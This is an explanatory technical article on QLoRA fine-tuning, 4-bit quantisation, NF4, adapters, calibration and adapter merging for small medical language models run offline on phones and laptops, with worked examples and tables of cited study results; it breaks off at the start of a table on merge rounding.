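# QLoRA fine-tuning and the reliability of small language models on phones and laptops

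## What fine-tuning, quantisation and calibration mean

QLoRA is a method for adapting a language model to a particular task on a single consumer graphics card. The developer stores the model's original weights in about four bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of added weights alongside them. After training, the developer usually merges the added weights into the model, compresses the result and ships it to a phone or laptop. Each step can change the model's answers and how reliable its confidence is.

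### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all of this computation is multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices. The entries of these matrices, called weights, make up almost all of the model's parameters. Training on a very large body of text sets their values. A model with 4 billion parameters is stored as 4 billion numbers, which take up about 8 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each. This 16-bit model is the baseline for measuring what compression loses. Small language models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, are the ones most often considered for phones, laptops and single graphics cards.

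Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller collection of examples from the intended job, such as medical questions with good answers. The training program compares the model's predictions with the example text, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes that text more probable. Over thousands of examples, these adjustments change the style of the model's answers, the subjects it handles well and sometimes how cautiously it answers.

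Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so the developer has to store another complete model for each task, as Hu, Shen and colleagues pointed out in *LoRA* (2021). A hundred adapted versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, would take up 35 TB.

### Why run a model on the device

Most people reach language models through a company's servers, and in medicine the usual objection to this is privacy. Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026), who present two medical models for phones and laptops in *MedPsy*, argue that symptom descriptions and clinical notes fall under strict laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, and that sending them across a network exposes them to attack. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, state that most healthcare settings cannot process protected health information in the cloud. That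 is too broad, since many hospitals keep records with cloud providers under contract, but a model on the device can process the information without sending it to the cloud.

Elsewhere, the obstacle is the internet connection. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026) describe a maternal-health assistant they built for Android phones with Nigeria in mind. They cite an International Telecommunication Union estimate that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025, and add that nominal mobile coverage does not guarantee a usable or affordable service. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, their assistant answered offline with a median wait of 14.3 seconds.

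Running costs fall too, because once the file is on the device there is no fee per question and each answer uses very little electricity. Vitabile and colleagues put the energy for one answer from their 4-billion-parameter model on an Apple laptop at about 232 joules, which a 10-watt lamp uses in 23 seconds. Phones, however, don't have enough memory. Eight gigabytes of weights would fill an 8 GB phone and leave no room for the operating system, so the weights have to shrink.

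### Quantisation, one block at a time

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to a short list of allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values. The program first divides a weight matrix into short blocks. For each block, it stores one integer code per weight and a single number, the block scale, that converts the codes back into real values. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic method, which sets the scale so that the range of codes just reaches the weight with the largest absolute value in the block.

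A block of four weights, 0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31, can be quantised to integer codes from −7 to 7. The largest weight has magnitude 0.50, so the step between neighbouring codes is 0.50 / 7 = 0.0714. Dividing each weight by the step and rounding gives the codes 2, −7, 0 and 4. Multiplying the codes by the step gives 0.143, −0.50, 0 and 0.286. Three of the four weights have changed, none by more than 0.03, and rounding could not change any weight in this block by more than half a step.

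If the block also contains an outlier of 2.0, the step grows to 2.0 / 7 = 0.286, four times its previous size.

| Original weight | Code, step 0.0714 | Restored value | Code, step 0.286 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.143 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −7 | −0.500 | −2 | −0.571 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.31 | 4 | 0.286 | 1 | 0.286 |
| 2.0 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 2.0 |

The weight 0.12 now becomes zero, and −0.50 is restored as a value 14% too large in magnitude. The weight 0.31 is restored to the same value as before, but only because a code happens to fall near it. The total error over the four original weights has more than tripled, from 0.077 to 0.246. Any weight in this block smaller than 0.143 in magnitude now becomes zero, while codes 2 to 6 are unused.

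Short blocks limit the loss of precision from an outlier, because it widens the steps only within its own block. They also need more memory for scales. In QLoRA, which uses blocks of 64 weights, a 32-bit scale per block adds half a bit per weight. QLoRA's storage format, NF4, replaces the evenly spaced values in the example with values spaced to suit the bell-shaped distribution that weights usually follow.

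The rounding method matters more when fewer bits are left. *CafeQ* (2025) proposes transforming the weights and rounding them more cleverly. It identifies outliers as the cause of the large errors from plain rounding to the nearest value. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the method raised the average benchmark score from 61.9 to 62.4 at 4 bits and from 52.0 to 60.6 at 3 bits.

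### Adapters

LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, attacks the other expense, that of training. It freezes the original weight matrix and learns a correction to it, in the form of two much smaller matrices that together make up an adapter. If X is the input to one layer of the model, W the frozen matrix and Y the output, the layer computes

Y = XW + sXL₁L₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the trainable matrices and s is a constant that sets how strongly the correction counts.

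Suppose W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and the adapter has rank 16. The input, a list of 2,560 numbers, goes through W as before. L₁ also reduces the same input to 16 numbers, one for each unit of rank, and L₂ expands those 16 back to 2,560. The layer scales the result by s and adds it to the ordinary output. Training W itself would mean adjusting 2,560 × 2,560 = 6,553,600 numbers. The adapter has 2 × 2,560 × 16 = 81,920, or 1.25% as many, and doubling the rank would double its size. Hu and colleagues fill one of the adapter's two matrices with zeros at the start of training, so the correction is zero and the adapted model initially gives the same outputs as the original.

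A correction that passes through only 16 numbers, and so has a rank of at most 16, cannot take every form that a full 2,560 by 2,560 matrix can. The method therefore works only if a new task requires a change that a low-rank correction can capture. Hu and colleagues found that this is often the case. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288, on tasks that included turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations. Teaching a model a good deal of new medicine may require a higher rank.

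QLoRA combines the two ideas by training 16-bit adapters alongside a base model stored in 4 bits. For a model with 65 billion parameters, this reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB. At each multiplication, the program converts the stored 4-bit codes back to 16-bit values, so the adapter learns its correction relative to the rounded weights. This matters when the developer merges the adapter into the base model.

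### Four properties of a reliable model

"Reliable" can refer to several properties of a medical model. These properties need separate names because compression can damage one without damaging another.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, usually on a test with an answer key. Because it is an average, it does not show which questions the model got wrong.

Sameness of answers means that the model on the phone gives the same answer to each question as the tested model did. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) coined the term "flip" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* for an answer that changes between right and wrong when the developer compresses the model. Flips in opposite directions can cancel out in the score. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of public test results, covers 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original.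 Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 of them, but in the median case among those 145, 7.2% of the answers had flipped. On a test of 1,000 questions, that would be 36 right answers lost and 36 gained. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy alone might suffice where the real task closely resembles the test. But a patient's questions seldom resemble a multiple-choice exam, and a doctor who reviewed only the original model's answers would not have seen the 36 new mistakes.

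Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. The confidence may be the probability the model assigns to its answer, or a figure it writes when a user asks for one. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes these written figures as generally miscalibrated, and gives the example of a model that wrote that it was "100% confident" in a wrong value for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica.

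An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration grew worse in neural networks even as their error rates fell. A standard fix is temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's overall confidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not affect classification accuracy. The usual summary measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), an average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

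Appropriate refusal and escalation means that the model declines harmful requests and sends people to a clinician or to emergency care when they need it. Reassuring someone who describes a danger sign is a failure, and so is answering a routine question with a needless referral. Okenla and colleagues defined four levels of response for their maternal-health assistant. It should answer routine questions clearly. When the information is unclear or incomplete, it should state the limits of what it can say, ask only for the information it needs and recommend care if appropriate. For a possible warning sign, it should recommend prompt assessment and ask further questions only if the answers affect what to do. For severe bleeding, a seizure, loss of consciousness or severe difficulty in breathing, it should direct the person to immediate emergency care in person, without reassurance or extended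 troubleshooting.

A developer who checks only exam scores can miss a decline in this last property. Twagirayezu and Mitra compressed Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, to 4 bits. It lost less than one percentage point on each of two medical exams, but its refusal rate on 450 harmful medical requests fell by 17.8% relative to the 16-bit version.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

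Papers on compression use "calibration" in a second sense, unrelated to confidence. Some quantisation methods run sample text, called "calibration data", through the model and use the results to decide how to round the weights. The subtitle of *CafeQ* begins with "Calibration-free", which means only that the method needs no such text.

Confusion between the two senses of "calibration" is worst in medical work, where both matter. Twagirayezu and Mitra first gave their quantisation program 128 samples of general text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They later tried clinical text instead and called this "clinical calibration substitution". A hurried reader could mistake this change of sample text for an attempt to make a model's confidence in clinical answers more trustworthy. "Sample text for quantisation" is a clumsier but safer name, because it reserves "calibration"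 for the match between confidence and accuracy.

### A model for medical questions on an 8 GB phone

Suppose a developer wants a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions offline on a phone with 8 GB of memory. The larger of the two models that Vitabile and colleagues built is similar. It takes up 8.3 GB at 16 bits per weight and 2.6 GB in Q4_K_M, a common setting of the llama.cpp software that uses roughly 4 to 5 bits per weight. On a OnePlus 13 phone, its memory use peaked at 3.98 GB. The plan is therefore feasible, and even larger models can fit on a phone. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), a version of a 27-billion-parameter model fits on an iPhone 17 Pro in 3.9 GB, though with little more than one bit per weight.

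It is easy to lose track of which model is which along the way. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes three models of under 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 2,000 annotated conversations between psychiatrists and patients, that occupy 1 to 2 GB each on the device. The paper credits QLoRA with the compression. But QLoRA compresses the base model for the duration of training, and a phone needs a file in a format that its own software can run; for one of the three models the developers made such a file in GGUF, the llama.cpp format. The shipped file, the exact one that users will run, is thus a different object from the model that came out of training. For the 4-billion-parameter model the work goes in this order:

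1. Train an adapter on medical examples with QLoRA.
2. Merge the adapter into the base weights and export the result.
3. Choose a size and a bit width that suit the phone, and quantise.
4. Compare the compressed model's answers with those of the 16-bit model, one question at a time.
5. Test medical accuracy, emergency advice and refusals.
6. Measure calibration, and repair it where confidence and accuracy have come apart.
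7. Run the shipped file on the phone itself.
8. Decide whether anyone may use it in care, and for what.

A good result at one step does not guarantee a good result at the next. Vitabile and colleagues' 4-bit file stays within one point of the 16-bit model's overall score, yet they warn that their models can make confident but incorrect medical statements. They rule out autonomous diagnosis and treatment, and say that real clinical decision support would first need a further safety review, prospective testing and regulatory clearance.

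## Fine-tuning a small model with QLoRA

Work on the medical model for the phone starts with a 4-billion-parameter base model, a file of medical questions with good answers, and a desktop computer with a graphics card. QLoRA trains the model on that file by repeating a short cycle, called a training step, hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

The training program takes a few examples and runs them through the model layer by layer. At each weight matrix it reads the 4-bit codes and their scales, works out the 16-bit values they represent, and multiplies the layer's input by those values. It also sends the input through the 16-bit adapter and adds the two results. In the notation used earlier for LoRA, the layer computes

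Y = XŴ + sXL₁L₂

where Ŵ is the matrix restored from its codes. The program discards Ŵ after the multiplication, so the card never holds the whole model at 16 bits.

After the last layer, the program compares the model's probabilities with the tokens of the reference answers and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave those tokens low probability. It then works backwards to find how each adapter weight should change. Let G be the gradient at a layer's output, that is, how much the loss would change for a small change in each number of Y. From G the program computes three things:

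- the gradient for L₂, which is s(XL₁)ᵀG
- the gradient for L₁, which is sXᵀGL₂ᵀ
- the gradient for X, which is GŴᵀ + sGL₂ᵀL₁ᵀ and goes on to the layer below

The gradient for X contains Ŵ, so the program has to restore the frozen weights again during the backward pass, even though it never changes them. It does not compute the gradient for W, which would have as many numbers as W. The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into updates, then adjusts L₁ and L₂. If L₂ starts at zero, the gradient for L₁ is also zero at the first step, so L₂ changes first.

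Dettmers and colleagues conclude from their tests that an adapter trained this way can both learn the new task and make up for the accuracy lost to rounding.

### Where the 16 values of NF4 come from

Most weights lie close to zero, so a format with evenly spaced values would rarely use the outer ones. NF4 instead places its 16 values by quantile, so that each should represent roughly the same number of weights. The 0.9 quantile of a distribution, for instance, is the value that 90% of it falls below.

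Estimating the quantiles of every matrix would be slow, and the fast approximations make large errors on outliers. But if the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, blocks differ only in scale, and one list of quantiles works for all of them. Dettmers and colleagues tested this assumption on Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. About 7.5% of its units failed a normality test, compared with the 5% that would fail by chance if all were normally distributed, so the assumption is approximately true.

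One difficulty is zero. Sixteen evenly spaced probabilities, arranged symmetrically, fall on either side of 0.5 and never on it, so none of the resulting values is exactly zero. Padding and other zero entries would then pick up an error. NF4 avoids this with two unequal halves:

1. On the positive side, take eight equal steps in probability from 0.5 up to about 0.968. The steps have to stop short of 1, where the quantile of a normal distribution is infinite.
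2. On the negative side, take seven equal steps from 0.5 down to about 0.032.
3. Convert these 15 probabilities to quantiles of the standard normal distribution, and add an exact zero.
4. Divide everything by the largest quantile, 1.848, so that the list runs from −1 to 1.

For example, the first positive step is at probability 0.5585, whose quantile is 0.147, and dividing that by 1.848 gives 0.080. To three decimals, the 16 values are −1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723 and 1.

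With these values, the block in the earlier example (0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31) comes back as 0.123, −0.50, 0.040 and 0.281. The total error is 0.042, compared with 0.077 for evenly spaced codes. Only the small weights become more accurate. The error for 0.31 is slightly larger than before because the gaps between values in the list widen away from zero.

Dettmers and colleagues call NF4 information-theoretically optimal, meaning that it uses all its codes equally often. This does not guarantee the smallest rounding error, so their measurements are better evidence for NF4. They averaged perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, over models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The average was 34.34 with 4-bit integers, 29.48 with the better of two ordinary 4-bit floating-point formats and 27.41 with NF4.

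### Double quantisation and paged optimisers

Double quantisation compresses the block scales, which otherwise add half a bit to each weight. The program groups them 256 at a time, subtracts their mean (they are all positive, so this centres them on zero) and stores each in 8 bits, with one 32-bit scale per group. The cost per weight becomes

8 / 64 + 32 / (64 × 256) = 0.125 + 0.002 = 0.127 bits.

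The saving of 0.373 bits per weight comes to about 190 MB on a 4-billion-parameter model and about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. Dettmers and colleagues saw no loss of quality from this saving.

Paged optimisers can prevent brief peaks in memory use from stopping a training run with an out-of-memory error. AdamW, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every trained weight. When a batch with an unusually long text fills the graphics card's memory, NVIDIA's unified memory moves these averages to the computer's main memory and brings them back when the optimiser needs them. Dettmers and colleagues found no slowdown on a 65-billion-parameter model with 16 examples per batch, but they did not measure how much frequent paging slows training.

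### Memory for a 4-billion-parameter model

Fully fine-tuning 65 billion parameters takes more than 780 GB according to the original paper, or about 12 bytes per parameter. That matches two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient and eight for the two running averages at 32 bits each. At that rate, four billion parameters would need about 48 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB consumer card. Activations, the intermediate results that the program keeps for the backward pass, would take up more memory on top of that.

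With QLoRA, the base model takes 4.127 bits per weight, or about 2.1 GB. This is a lower limit, because programs usually leave some layers at 16 bits. If the model has a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a width of 2,560, its token embedding table has 384 million entries, and keeping it at 16 bits adds nearly 0.6 GB.

The adapter is small. *AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) reports that a rank-8 adapter on all the main matrices of Phi-3-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, has 12.6 million weights. A rank-16 adapter would have twice as many, so 30 million is a reasonable round figure for the medical model's adapter.

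| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Base weights in NF4, with double quantisation | 2.1 GB |
| Extra for a token table left at 16 bits | 0.6 GB |
| Adapter, 30 million weights at 16 bits | 0.06 GB |
| Gradients for the adapter | 0.06 GB |
| AdamW's two averages at 32 bits | 0.24 GB |
| Total before activations | about 3.1 GB |

Paging the optimiser can free at most a quarter of a gigabyte here, so it will rescue only a run that barely overflows.

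The memory used by activations is harder to predict because it grows with the length of the texts and the number of examples per batch. Gradient checkpointing reduces it by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. Dettmers and colleagues report that this cuts memory from 567 MB to 18 MB for one 512-token text in a 7-billion-parameter model. A larger vocabulary also takes more memory, because the model computes a score for every possible token at every position. Islam trained Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini with the same batch size and text limit. Llama is the smaller model, but its memory use peaked at 8.07 GiB, compared with 4.30 GiB for Phi (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). Islam attributes most of the difference to Llama's vocabulary, which is four times as large.

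A 4-billion-parameter model should therefore train comfortably on a 12 GB card. An 8 GB card would probably be enough with short texts and one example at a time. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (Avinash, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an 8 GB card with texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and memory use peaked between 6.2 and 8.1 GB. The paper also attributes a 25% speed increase to a paged optimiser, but batch size and text length changed in the same run, so the increase is weak evidence that paging caused it.

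QLoRA is optional for models of this size on a 24 GB card. Islam's 16-bit LoRA runs peaked at 9.31 GiB for Phi-3-mini and 11.96 GiB for Llama-3.2-3B, and they finished sooner than the QLoRA runs.

### How QLoRA compares with 16-bit training

The original evidence for QLoRA comes from a 2023 study by Dettmers and colleagues. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters on two instruction datasets, with the base model stored in 16-bit or in one of two 4-bit formats. They tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Mean accuracy was 53.0% with 16-bit adapters on a 16-bit base, 52.2% with a base in ordinary 4-bit floats and 53.1% with a base in NF4 with double quantisation.

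NF4 nearly matches the 16-bit version only on average. In single comparisons it ranged from 1.3 points behind to 1.4 points ahead. The paper covers smaller models only in a separate test of T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, which measured word overlap with reference answers and also found no consistent loss. The main comparison uses only academic benchmarks. The paper reports no calibration results and no tests of a model quantised again after merging an adapter, so it does not show whether a medical model of 4 billion parameters would keep its accuracy and calibration when deployed on a phone.

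Islam's tests come closer to that size. Each model trained for one pass over 170,000 questions of everyday reasoning, then took eight tests.

| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit LoRA | Accuracy, QLoRA | Peak memory, 16-bit LoRA | Peak memory, QLoRA | Extra speed of 16-bit LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73.1% | 71.9% | 7.81 GiB | 6.47 GiB | 32% |
| phi-1.5 (1.4B) | 74.8% | 74.7% | 5.18 GiB | 3.83 GiB | 42% |
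| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.0% | 83.3% | 11.96 GiB | 8.07 GiB | 24% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 87.3% | 87.0% | 9.31 GiB | 4.30 GiB | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 88.8% | 19.06 GiB | 10.04 GiB | 22% |

QLoRA scores lower in every row, though mostly by less than a point. Chance variation between runs explains some of this. On phi-1.5, three runs of one method with the same random seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, by about a quarter of a point. The 1.2-point gap on Llama-3.2-1B is larger than the spread among the QLoRA runs there, but the 16-bit figure comes from a single run. The two rows for models closest in size to the medical model suggest that QLoRA would lower its score on easy multiple-choice questions by well under one point.

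QLoRA can match 16-bit LoRA and still fall short of full fine-tuning. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to turn questions into database queries. QLoRA got 53.2% of the queries exactly right and 16-bit LoRA 53.4%, but full fine-tuning reached about 71%. Those adapters covered only two kinds of matrix in each layer, and the gap can almost disappear with wider coverage. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) put 16-bit adapters of rank 64 on all the linear layers (the main weight matrices) of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The adapters achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss, though full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 comparisons.

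Shakya, Khaneja and Wagholikar (2025) made the closest medical comparison in *For clinical data extraction, QLoRA attains accuracy close to LoRA*. They used 60,000 clinical summaries from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, with annotations for diagnosis, laboratory values, drug treatment and other categories. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B to extract 13 of these categories, and held out a tenth of the summaries for testing. The three versions used 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit bases, with the same training settings.

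The 16-bit version scored 0.79 for single-word overlap with the annotators' text, 0.69 for word-pair overlap and 0.82 for similarity of meaning. It scored 0.78 on a strict count of correctly matched medical terms. These scores were 10 to 20 points higher than the original model's on a 100-point scale. The quantised versions gained 8 to 14 points. The paper reports that they differed from the 16-bit version by 1 to 4 points in one place and 2 to 4 in others.

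| Base during training | Graphics cards | Memory after set-up | Peak memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 | 14.95 GB | 35.05 GB | 29.0 hours |
| 8-bit | 3 | 13.60 GB | 37.03 GB | 40.2 hours |
| 4-bit | 2 | 13.03 GB | 23.85 GB | 42.7 hours |

The 8-bit base had a higher peak memory use than the 16-bit base and took 11 hours longer to train. The 4-bit base cut peak memory by a third. The paper reports that the quantised models took 28 to 32% longer, but those figures are shares of their own, longer training time. Compared with the 16-bit run, the 8-bit run took 39% longer and the 4-bit run took 47% longer. The 4-bit run still used fewer card-hours, with 85 (two cards for 42.7 hours) compared with 116 for the 16-bit run.

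The study's results apply only partly to the phone model, for two reasons. Shakya and colleagues merged each adapter into a 16-bit base before testing, so their scores are for 16-bit models whose adapters were trained on quantised weights. They also tested extraction, which mostly means finding words already on the page, whereas a medical assistant often has to answer from what it has learned. A loss of up to four points on extraction, the easier task, is a reason for the developer to repeat the comparison on questions of that kind.

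### Choosing the settings

Two medical projects from autumn 2026 provide practical examples of a fine-tuning recipe. *PharmAI* (Anantharajan, Loganathan and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to write 2,144 questions and answers from 600 passages of four medical textbooks, then trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on them. Training used at most 5.8 GB of the 6 GB of memory on a laptop graphics card. *Labadain-MedQA* (De Jesus and Nunes, 2026) machine-translated 39,077 medical questions and answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, and trained six models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on a 24 GB card.

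Their settings differ a good deal from one another and from those in the studies above. Developers usually set the adapter's strength s through a number called alpha, where s = alpha / rank. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

| Recipe | Rank | Alpha | Strength s | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues, 7B chat model | 64 | 16 | 0.25 | 0.0002 | about 3 |
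| Shakya and colleagues | 256 | 128 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Islam | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Anantharajan and colleagues | 16 | 32 | 2 | 0.0002 | up to 3 |
| De Jesus and Nunes | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.00002 | 3 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, 16-bit base | 64 | 32 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 |

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, varies fifty-fold. O'Neill and colleagues found the same best value, 0.001, at every size they tried, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A developer who copies a full fine-tuning rate into a LoRA run will probably make updates that are too small, so the loss will fall slowly and still be falling when training ends. At 0.003, some runs became unstable. Their validation loss, measured on examples held out of training, ended well above its lowest point, and 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B finished worse than the untrained model. At 0.001, a schedule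 that gradually lowers the rate beat a constant rate in all six comparisons.

These results come from 16-bit base models and four commercial datasets. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) argues that the best learning rate depends on the model and the task. Short trial runs at 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 would be a sensible start for the medical model.

If the rank is too low, the validation loss levels off early, as Anantharajan and colleagues saw in trials at rank 8. They kept rank 16 because rank 32 brought no gain over it. O'Neill and colleagues found gains up to about rank 64 on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but rank 32 did almost as well. Dettmers and colleagues saw no effect of rank between 8 and 64 once adapters covered every layer.

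Raising the rank without adjusting the learning rate can harm the model. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) explains that rank, alpha, starting values and learning rate together determine the size of each update, so a learning rate that used to work can stop working when one of the others changes. Islam had this problem when fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B with QLoRA. Accuracy was 71.9% at rank 8, 69.9% at rank 16 and 37.2% at rank 32, which is no better than guessing, yet the validation loss at rank 32 looked normal. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss ranks models sensibly within one fixed recipe, but Islam's result shows that relying on it is risky when the recipe changes. The developer should also test each candidate on a few hundred medical questions.

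Dettmers and colleagues found that the choice of layers mattered more than rank. At 7 billion parameters, adapters on all linear layers matched full fine-tuning, but adapters on only the query and value matrices, two of the matrices a model uses to relate each token to the others, did not. Anantharajan and colleagues found no significant loss when they left adapters off the feed-forward matrices, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. However, their models were given a textbook passage during that test, so they depended less on stored facts. An offline assistant without such passages should have adapters on every linear layer, since the adapters take little memory.

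Training for too many epochs makes the model memorise its examples. Training loss keeps falling while validation loss starts to rise. O'Neill and colleagues saw validation loss start to rise after about two epochs, while the answers did not improve and the models became worse at following general instructions. A medical assistant relies on such instructions, for example to keep answers short or to send people with danger signs to emergency care. De Jesus and Nunes trained for three epochs but saved the model every 250 updates and kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which limits overfitting.

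More data of the same kind may help less than better data. Dettmers and colleagues found that the choice of dataset changed MMLU scores by 1.5 to 8 points, while adding examples or epochs changed them by half a point at most. Anantharajan and colleagues manually checked 50 of the textbook questions and rated 9% of the answers partly correct and 3% wrong. If the same rates hold for all 1,506 training examples, the models were trained on about 45 wrong answers.

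A chat template is the fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. If the template used in training differs from the one on the phone, the model may fail to stop, or may go on to write the user's next question. Even a change in the prompt's wording can reduce accuracy. Shakya and colleagues trained with a short, plain prompt, and the fine-tuned models scored lower when later given a detailed prompt with three worked examples, although the same prompt had helped the original model. A developer who adds new markers to the vocabulary must also train and save their entries in the token table, according to the notes that Dettmers and colleagues published with their code.

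Most recipes compute the loss on answers only, so that training does not teach the model to write questions. Dettmers and colleagues found that this raised MMLU scores from 37.5% to 38.6%, averaged over four datasets. Anantharajan and colleagues adopted it because small models trained on raw textbook passages tended to keep writing textbook prose, but removing it did not significantly change their scores. It is a simple precaution with a modest benefit, and a developer can check that it is working by printing one example with the ignored tokens marked.

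Held-out examples are useful only if they are separate from the training data. Several questions written from one textbook passage share its facts, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training questions into the test. The model would then score very well on the test but worse on questions from elsewhere. Anantharajan and colleagues therefore split by passage, though their test questions still come from the same four books, and the same large model wrote the reference answers. In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) used 450 annotated stroke records to train a model to extract facts, and these were separate from the 1,166 records they studied. They then fed reviewers' corrections from the pipeline back into the adapter, which weakens that separation.

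Some failures don't show in the settings. Anantharajan and colleagues warn that gradient checkpointing with LoRA needs an extra software switch, and that every adapter gradient is zero without it. The run still finishes normally, but the model has learned nothing. The easiest check is to look at the adapter matrix that started at zero. If it is still zero after some updates, training is not working. Numerical format can also cause errors. When Dettmers and colleagues did the 16-bit calculations in fp16, whose largest value is 65,504, only 80% of their 7-billion-parameter runs finished without error. bfloat16 has a much wider range and is the safer choice on cards that support it.

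Even after a successful run, a developer can overestimate the gain from fine-tuning by comparing the result only with the quantized base model. De Jesus and Nunes tested their largest model, Gemma 4 12B, on 325 questions from US medical licensing exams translated into Tetun. In NF4, the model answered 158 correctly before fine-tuning and 175 with its adapter, but the untrained model at 16 bits had answered 180. The fine-tuned model beat that score only after de Jesus and Nunes merged the adapter into the 16-bit weights, when it answered 198.

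## Merging the adapter and exporting the model

After training, the developer has the unchanged base model in NF4 and a separate adapter file, which is about 60 MB for the medical model. A phone usually cannot run this pair, because NF4 is used mainly for training on graphics cards and phone software reads other formats, such as GGUF.

Changing the format of the base is risky because training fitted the adapter to the NF4 weights. In the earlier notation, training tuned Ŵ + D, where D = sL₁L₂ is the adapter's change. Adding the same adapter to the original weights gives W + D, which differs from Ŵ + D by the rounding error in every weight. Part of D may compensate for that error, but Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that an adapter can restore the original weights only if the rounding error has a rank no higher than the adapter's,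 which almost never happens. Merging straight into the NF4 weights also introduces error, because an NF4 value plus a small change is seldom another NF4 value and the program has to round again.

The developer can keep the adapter separate, merge it into either the original 16-bit weights or the unpacked NF4 weights and then quantise the result, or train in a way that makes the merge exact.

### Keeping the adapter separate

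The phone can store the 4-bit base model and the adapter separately, and add the adapter's output to the base model's output at each layer. This avoids the errors that merging can introduce. It also lets users download a correction to the medical adapter as a 60 MB file instead of a new model file of more than 2 GB.

A separate adapter slows the model because it adds extra multiplications. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed a 4-bit Llama model with 8 billion parameters on a data-centre card. Each token took 144.9 milliseconds with a separate adapter and 116.8 without, so the adapter increased the time per token by 24%. This was a single run, and the slowdown on a phone could be quite different.

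Software can also apply an adapter wrongly without reporting an error. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) describes two such faults. On a small development model, the software rounded the base's output to 16 bits before adding the adapter's, and the adapter worked at 40 to 50% of its strength. On a much larger model, the software did not apply the adapter to 80 of the 232 modules it covered. Even when the software works correctly, the base's rounding errors differ from those the adapter was trained with unless the phone can read NF4.

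### How rounding affects a merge

Merging adds the adapter's update, D, to the base weights and stores the sum as a single matrix. Rounding that matrix to the target format may erase D, depending on whether the base weights were already values the format allows.

The block from the background example (0.12, −0.50, 0.03 and 0.31, with a step of 0.0714) shows why. Suppose the adapter adds 0.02 to the three smaller weights and leaves −0.50 unchanged, so the block scale stays the same. In a base already on the grid, the weight 0.12 has become 0.143, or code 2. Adding 0.02 gives 0.163, which is 2.28 steps, so rounding returns it to code 2 and erases the change. Only an increase of more than half a step, or 0.0357, would have moved the weight to the next code.

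| Original weight | Value on the grid | Grid value plus 0.02 | Result after rounding | Original plus 0.02 | Result after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
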